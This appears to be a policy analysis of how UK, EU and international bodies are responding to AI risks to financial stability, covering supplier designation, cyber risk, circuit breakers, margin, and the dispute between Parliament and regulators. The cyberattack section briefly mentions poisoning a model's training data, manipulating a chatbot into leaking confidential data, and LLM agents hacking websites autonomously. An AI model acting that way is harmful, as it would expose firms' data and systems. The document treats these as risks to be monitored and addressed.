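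In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The committee welcomed the July designations but said that the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The FPC said in 2025 that suppliers of data and AI models might one day qualify for designation.

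Starting with cloud companies seems reasonable because their services are already essential to many firms, and the FSB found model training more competitive than the rest of the supply chain. The case for doing so will weaken if banks move critical work onto one or two models that they can't easily replace.

Designating AI developers would do little to address the FPC's lending scenario, because the regime focuses on resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers quickly after a failure. A credit model that never goes offline could still misjudge which borrowers will repay.

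The European Union acted earlier and more broadly. In November 2025 it designated 19 technology firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, as critical to finance, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such firms.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

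The FSB expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Generative AI reduces the skill needed to mount an attack, speeds up preparation and makes it easier to impersonate someone. Banks can use the same technology to detect intrusions and respond faster, but they were adopting it cautiously, and criminals don't have to follow the same rules. The FSB also cited a survey of cybersecurity experts at central banks, most of whom thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks for security, which could still be true if defenders catch up later.

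Five months later, the FPC described a possible "technological arms race" and called the overall effect on financial stability uncertain. Firms in the 2024 AI Survey expected both the cyber risks and the security benefits of AI to grow over the next three years. The FSB was predicting who would gain first, while the FPC was judging the overall effect, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Firms' own AI systems also give attackers new targets. Attackers might corrupt the data a model learns from or manipulate a chatbot into revealing confidential information. The FPC warns that an attack could do much more damage if many large firms used a model with the same security weakness.

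The IMF reports that finance and insurance firms' share of all cyberattacks more than doubled over a decade. It also cites an estimate that the most financial firms might lose to cyber incidents in a year rose from $300 million in 2017 to $2.2 billion. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and the IMF notes that nobody keeps a database of AI cyberattacks. Much of the increase came before generative AI was widely available.

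Most attacks on a single firm don't threaten the system. The FSB is most concerned about attacks on central banks, market infrastructure and other services that firms can't easily replace. Outages are also assessed by how easily firms can replace the service. The IMF gives the example of a 2023 ransomware attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which reportedly affected trading in US government bonds. The attack is not known to have involved AI.

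The evidence of AI's role in fraud is more direct. In 2024 criminals reportedly used fake video and audio to trick an employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong into paying them $25 million. Fraud on this scale is too small to endanger the financial system. The FSB expected that, for a while, fake content would be easier to make than to detect.

False information could do more harm if it caused a panic. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared to move US share prices briefly. The IMF also mentions reports of an online manipulation campaign against First Republic, a US bank that failed that year. But the bank had serious financial problems, so its failure is weak evidence that disinformation alone can bring down a healthy bank.

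The FSB expects generative AI to make cyberattacks more numerous, more novel and more likely to succeed, for example by helping criminals to write malicious software and invent false identities. Research cited by the FSB gives this forecast some support. In *LLM agents can autonomously hack websites* (2024), Fang and colleagues found that leading language models could carry out successful attacks on their own.

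That research shows what attackers could do with AI but doesn't measure how often they do it. It also looked at websites rather than financial firms specifically, and large banks are probably better defended than most organisations. It is therefore reasonable for the FPC to be uncertain about the effect on financial stability. Smaller suppliers may be a bigger worry, since an attacker who can't break into a bank may be able to disrupt a company the bank depends on.

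The FSB noted in 2024 that open models create a dilemma. They make banks less dependent on a few suppliers, but criminals can use them too, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator that wanted more competition among AI suppliers might therefore have to accept some extra cyber risk.

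## Recommendations, monitoring and coordination

All three bodies accept that existing rules deal with many of the risks from AI. A bank must manage its models and suppliers whether or not they involve AI, and the ban on market manipulation still applies when a program does the trading. The bodies differ over what else to do. The IMF proposed changes to the way markets work, the Financial Stability Board asked authorities to gather more information, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) promised to monitor the risks.

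### The IMF's measures

IMF staff want exchanges and regulators to check their circuit breakers, the rules that pause trading when prices move too far too fast. For example, an exchange might stop trading for 15 minutes if a share index falls by 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to find out why prices are falling, raise cash and decide whether to buy. In a fire sale, indebted funds would still have to sell, but other investors would have more time to notice that the assets were cheap.

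If AI makes prices move faster, the existing limits that trigger circuit breakers may no longer suit the market. A low limit may halt trading when prices are only adjusting to real news, while a high one may allow most of the damage to happen before the halt. The chapter warns that badly designed circuit breakers can make prices swing more. This could happen if traders who see the limit approaching rush to sell while they still can, and trading programs that had all learned to expect a halt might do so together. IMF staff also suggest testing algorithms in controlled environments under extreme conditions.

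The second measure for markets is a review of margin, the money that traders hand over to cover possible losses. Clearing houses collect a deposit, called initial margin, and then variation margin whenever the trade loses value. Suppose a fund has bought futures contracts on shares worth 1,000 and deposited 50. If the shares fall by 3%, the fund must quickly pay 30 in variation margin. The clearing house may also raise the required deposit to 80 because the market has become more volatile, and demand another 30. The fund must then find 60 in cash while prices are falling, and may have to sell other assets to get it.

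Faster price moves would leave firms less time to find the money for margin calls, which are demands for larger deposits. A clearing house that asks for larger deposits in calm times has less need to raise them in a crisis, but it also makes everyday trading more expensive. The IMF wants authorities to review this balance and help firms prepare for large margin calls. International standard-setters made similar proposals in 2022, so AI is an extra reason for work that regulators already wanted to do.

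The IMF recommends that authorities require non-banks to identify themselves and disclose information relevant to AI, to make these firms less opaque. Each large trader would have a unique identifier and report its activity to its broker, where authorities could monitor it. Even without seeing the funds' models, authorities could use these records to find that twenty funds were selling the same bond, though not whether AI was the reason.

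The IMF also wants financial firms to map the data, models and technology that their AI depends on, and to update the maps regularly. Existing rules require firms to assess the combined effect of their models, but not to check whether those models rely on the same data. A supervisor with maps from thirty banks could find a component that they all share, which an individual bank can't see in the FPC's lending scenario. Mapping may be the most useful item on the IMF's list, because shared components also matter for herding and outages.

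Other measures are for over-the-counter markets, where two parties trade directly instead of through an exchange, as in most bond and currency trading. The IMF's interviewees expected AI to spread first in shares and derivatives, so these measures are mainly preparation. Authorities could collect and publish more detail about trades, encourage dealers to keep quoting prices, and require margin on derivatives that don't go through a clearing house. In a crisis, central banks could lend to the banks that act as dealers. That might bring buyers back, although dealers who expect such help may take more risk beforehand.

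The IMF recommended that authorities coordinate their oversight of suppliers and make their rules for suppliers compatible across countries. It also wanted firms to have procedures for preventing cyberattacks and recovering from them.

### The Financial Stability Board's suggestions

The Financial Stability Board suggested that authorities close the gaps in their data, check whether their rules address the vulnerabilities it had found, and improve their ability to supervise AI. Its examples include running surveys, requiring regulated firms to report on their AI use, and talking more to AI developers. When authorities check their rules, they could look for unfair differences between sectors, or between established banks and new technology firms. They could also share good practice with other countries, involve data and privacy regulators, and use AI tools in their own supervision.

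These suggestions don't tell regulators which rules to change. That is reasonable, since the FSB had just described how little anyone knew about AI use in finance, but it makes it hard to tell whether a member has followed the suggestions.

### The FPC's monitoring plan

The Bank of England's FPC proposed no new rules. Instead, it listed the information it would use to follow each of its four risks.

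| Risk | Main sources of information |
|---|---|
| AI in lending and insurance decisions | AI Survey; supervisors' contacts with firms; information from other authorities |
| AI in markets | AI Survey; conversations with traders and supervisors; data on price swings and positions; outside research |
| Failures at AI suppliers | AI Survey; suppliers' market shares; supervisors' contacts with firms |
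| Cyberattacks | A joint taskforce of authorities and firms; supervisors' contacts; a G7 group of cyber experts |

The committee may add to these sources if the risks grow. It could have firms report incidents involving AI, or ask supervisors to compare how several lenders use AI models. It could also run a system-wide exercise to examine how the reactions of many firms to the same shock would combine. The exercise could reveal, for example, that twenty funds all plan to sell at the same price.

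The FPC gave two examples of developments that might justify further measures. If AI made market positions much more correlated, or made firms sell more readily as prices fell, the committee might have to adjust its existing work on borrowing by non-banks. If firms came to depend more on the same models or suppliers, those suppliers might need a different kind of oversight. Neither example includes a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the FPC is to acting.

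### Whether to wait

The FPC is the only one of the three with legal powers over a financial system, yet it asked for the least new action. One reason is that the UK had already done some of what the IMF recommended. It had a law on critical suppliers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s 2023 principles on model risk for banks took AI into account. The FPC must also support the government's economic policy where this doesn't conflict with financial stability, and its report describes AI as a possible source of growth.

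Its caution was also typical of supervisors in large capital markets. IMF staff reviewed 26 authorities in these markets and found that they had mostly clarified existing rules and consulted firms, with little enforcement.

One argument for waiting to make rules is that nobody knew in 2025 which uses of AI would spread, and a rule that fits one kind of model may suit the next one badly. Firms were being careful anyway. Most of the IMF's interviewees considered a person "in the loop" essential to any AI-based strategy. Rules that discouraged AI might also deprive banks of better fraud detection and risk management. Finally, a badly chosen safeguard can make a crisis worse, as the IMF warned in the case of circuit breakers.

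However, safeguards take a long time to build. The FPC called for measures on critical suppliers in 2021, but the first designations took effect only in July 2026. If regulators take five years to respond to a risk they have already recognised, they need to act before it is obvious. The AI Survey appears in three rows of the FPC's plan, but it has recently taken place only every two years, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

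Regulators have much more reason to wait on some measures than on others. A new circuit breaker could do harm if they misjudge how AI will trade. A map of which banks use which models would take firms some time and money to produce, but it would be useful under almost any forecast. The FPC could have asked for such maps in 2025 without deciding how dangerous AI was.

### The dispute with Parliament

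Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January, after an inquiry of almost a year. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee found that regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon their "wait and see" approach.

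The Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. It also asked the FCA to explain, before the end of 2026, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand their firms' systems. If the Treasury was slow to designate critical suppliers, the committee wanted the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to press it with a formal recommendation. HFW's *AI in financial services* points out that the Treasury Committee can't impose any of these measures.

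The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was most critical of the delay over suppliers. She wrote in *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks* that the government already had the powers to protect people better against outages but was "dragging its feet".

The authorities' replies appeared on 16 April. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank rejected the committee's description, arguing that existing rules already apply to AI and that any intervention should be proportionate to the risk.

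The Bank of England replied in a seven-page letter from its deputy governor Sarah Breeden. Breeden wrote that the PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and discussed model risk with the chief risk officers of large firms. A taskforce of authorities and firms had agreed how banks and AI suppliers should divide responsibility for security, and had written two scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattacks for firms to use in tests. Members of the AI Consortium were studying dependence on outside models and how AI might make trouble spread faster in markets.

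Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption so that its broader stress tests would cover a wide range of outcomes, and was working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. Breeden added that the Bank's herding simulations with partners abroad could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. This might help address the danger of a program that seeks only profit, like Hall's imaginary "Flo".

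But the letter doesn't commit the Bank to the separate AI stress test that the committee wanted in order to make firms better prepared. Officials can learn what might go wrong from scenario analysis inside the Bank, but a stress test also requires each firm to work out its own losses and consider whether it could bear them.

"Wait and see" was therefore an unfair description of the Bank's research but a fairer one of its policy, because most of the work in the letter is monitoring, discussion and guidance. Breeden's reason for not going further yet was that the FPC had found no sign that financial firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. The committee warned, however, that the risks could increase rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

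Hillier partly accepted the Bank's answer. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) quotes the chair as "pleased" that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The Treasury had said only that it expected to make its first decisions on suppliers that year, and it made them in time for the July designations.

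In early April, before the letters came out, the AI developer Anthropic launched a new model called Mythos. Experts said the model's strong coding ability could help people find and exploit security flaws. Bruce reports a warning from Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, that the company might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that UK financial authorities held urgent talks with the government's cybersecurity agency and leading financial institutions. Anthropic was also preparing to offer the model to British banks, which could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

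Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that risks to financial stability had increased since January (transcript, *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports*, 2026). The two main reasons Bailey gave were the effect of the most advanced AI on cyber risk and the conflict in the Middle East. When explaining how the Bank allocates its staff, Bailey said that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly".

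The ability of a model built outside finance caused the alarm, and a survey of how banks use AI would not have revealed that ability. The FPC had allowed for this in 2025 by planning to follow AI capabilities beyond the financial system with help from the government's AI Security Institute.

### How the bodies coordinate

No country can monitor these risks alone, because hedge funds trade across borders and banks in many countries rent computing power from the same American companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the main place where authorities compare what they know. Bailey now chairs it as well as running the Bank of England. The chair can influence what the FSB works on but can't make members act on that work.

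The Bank also works on AI and cybersecurity through the expert group of the G7, which brings together large advanced economies. The PRA co-chairs work on AI at the international association of insurance supervisors. The trading experiment with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements goes further than exchanging existing evidence, because the partners produce new evidence together.

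In October 2025 the FSB followed up its 2024 report with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. South Africa, which then led the G20 group of major economies, had requested it. The FSB surveyed its member authorities for the report and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys of firms. They used different definitions of AI, usually let firms choose whether to take part, and often collected data only once or at irregular intervals. Just over half of the supervisors with such data published any of it.

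Authorities knew much less about the risks themselves. Many tracked cyber incidents and asked firms about outside suppliers, but their general records made it hard to identify cases involving AI. Herding, the top concern in the IMF's interviews, was among the least measured risks. Few authorities collected any information on whether AI was making markets more correlated, and some of those that did simply asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which measures opinion.

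To improve monitoring, the FSB offered possible indicators, some direct and some proxies. A direct indicator might be the number of banks that use one supplier's model for an important service. A proxy might be the number of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which some authorities already track. Proxies are cheaper to collect but can mislead, as the IMF's figures on job advertisements suggest. The FSB admits that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities remains hard.

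The report applies its approach to the supply chain for generative AI. Firms seemed to be making little use of generative AI in critical operations so far, but they were exploring uses that could leave them dependent on a few suppliers. To assess suppliers, the FSB kept the tests from its 2024 report, including criticality and substitutability. Criticality is central to the method, but authorities had told the FSB that they found it difficult to judge for AI services.

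In 2026 the FSB moved from measuring AI to advising on its use. Breeden's letter says the FSB's priority for the year is to work with international standard-setters on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Such practices could give supervisors in different countries a common idea of good management, though FSB members would still decide whether to enforce them.

### Which requests have led to action

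Authorities have made the most progress on overseeing suppliers. The UK and the EU have both designated critical suppliers and agreed to cooperate on overseeing them. This is close to the coordinated oversight that the IMF recommended, although the UK's list contains no specialist AI developer.

There has been less progress on data. The FPC wanted more responses to the AI Survey from sectors where too few firms had responded, and many more firms took part in 2026 than in 2024. The FSB learned a lot about its members' monitoring, but mainly found that the gaps it had identified a year earlier remained. The FSB's call for authorities to check their rules has had some effect in the UK, where the PRA planned to build on its model risk principles during 2026.

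The IMF's proposals for markets have had the least visible effect. Breeden's letter covers the Bank's work on AI in detail but doesn't mention circuit breakers or margin. The FPC discussed margin in 2026, but because of hedge funds' borrowing, not AI. At the July hearing Stephen Blyth, an external member, argued for margin or "haircuts" on repo, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow 98 against bonds worth 100 and must supply the other 2 itself, which limits its leverage to 50 times. With no haircut, it can borrow the full price, so the loan terms don't limit its leverage.

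Bailey also preferred to tackle this borrowing through market rules instead of bank rules, but told the committee that the Bank's ideas had received mixed responses. In 2025 the FPC had said it might adjust its work on non-bank leverage if AI made markets more correlated. More than a year later, it had not decided what the basic rules should be.
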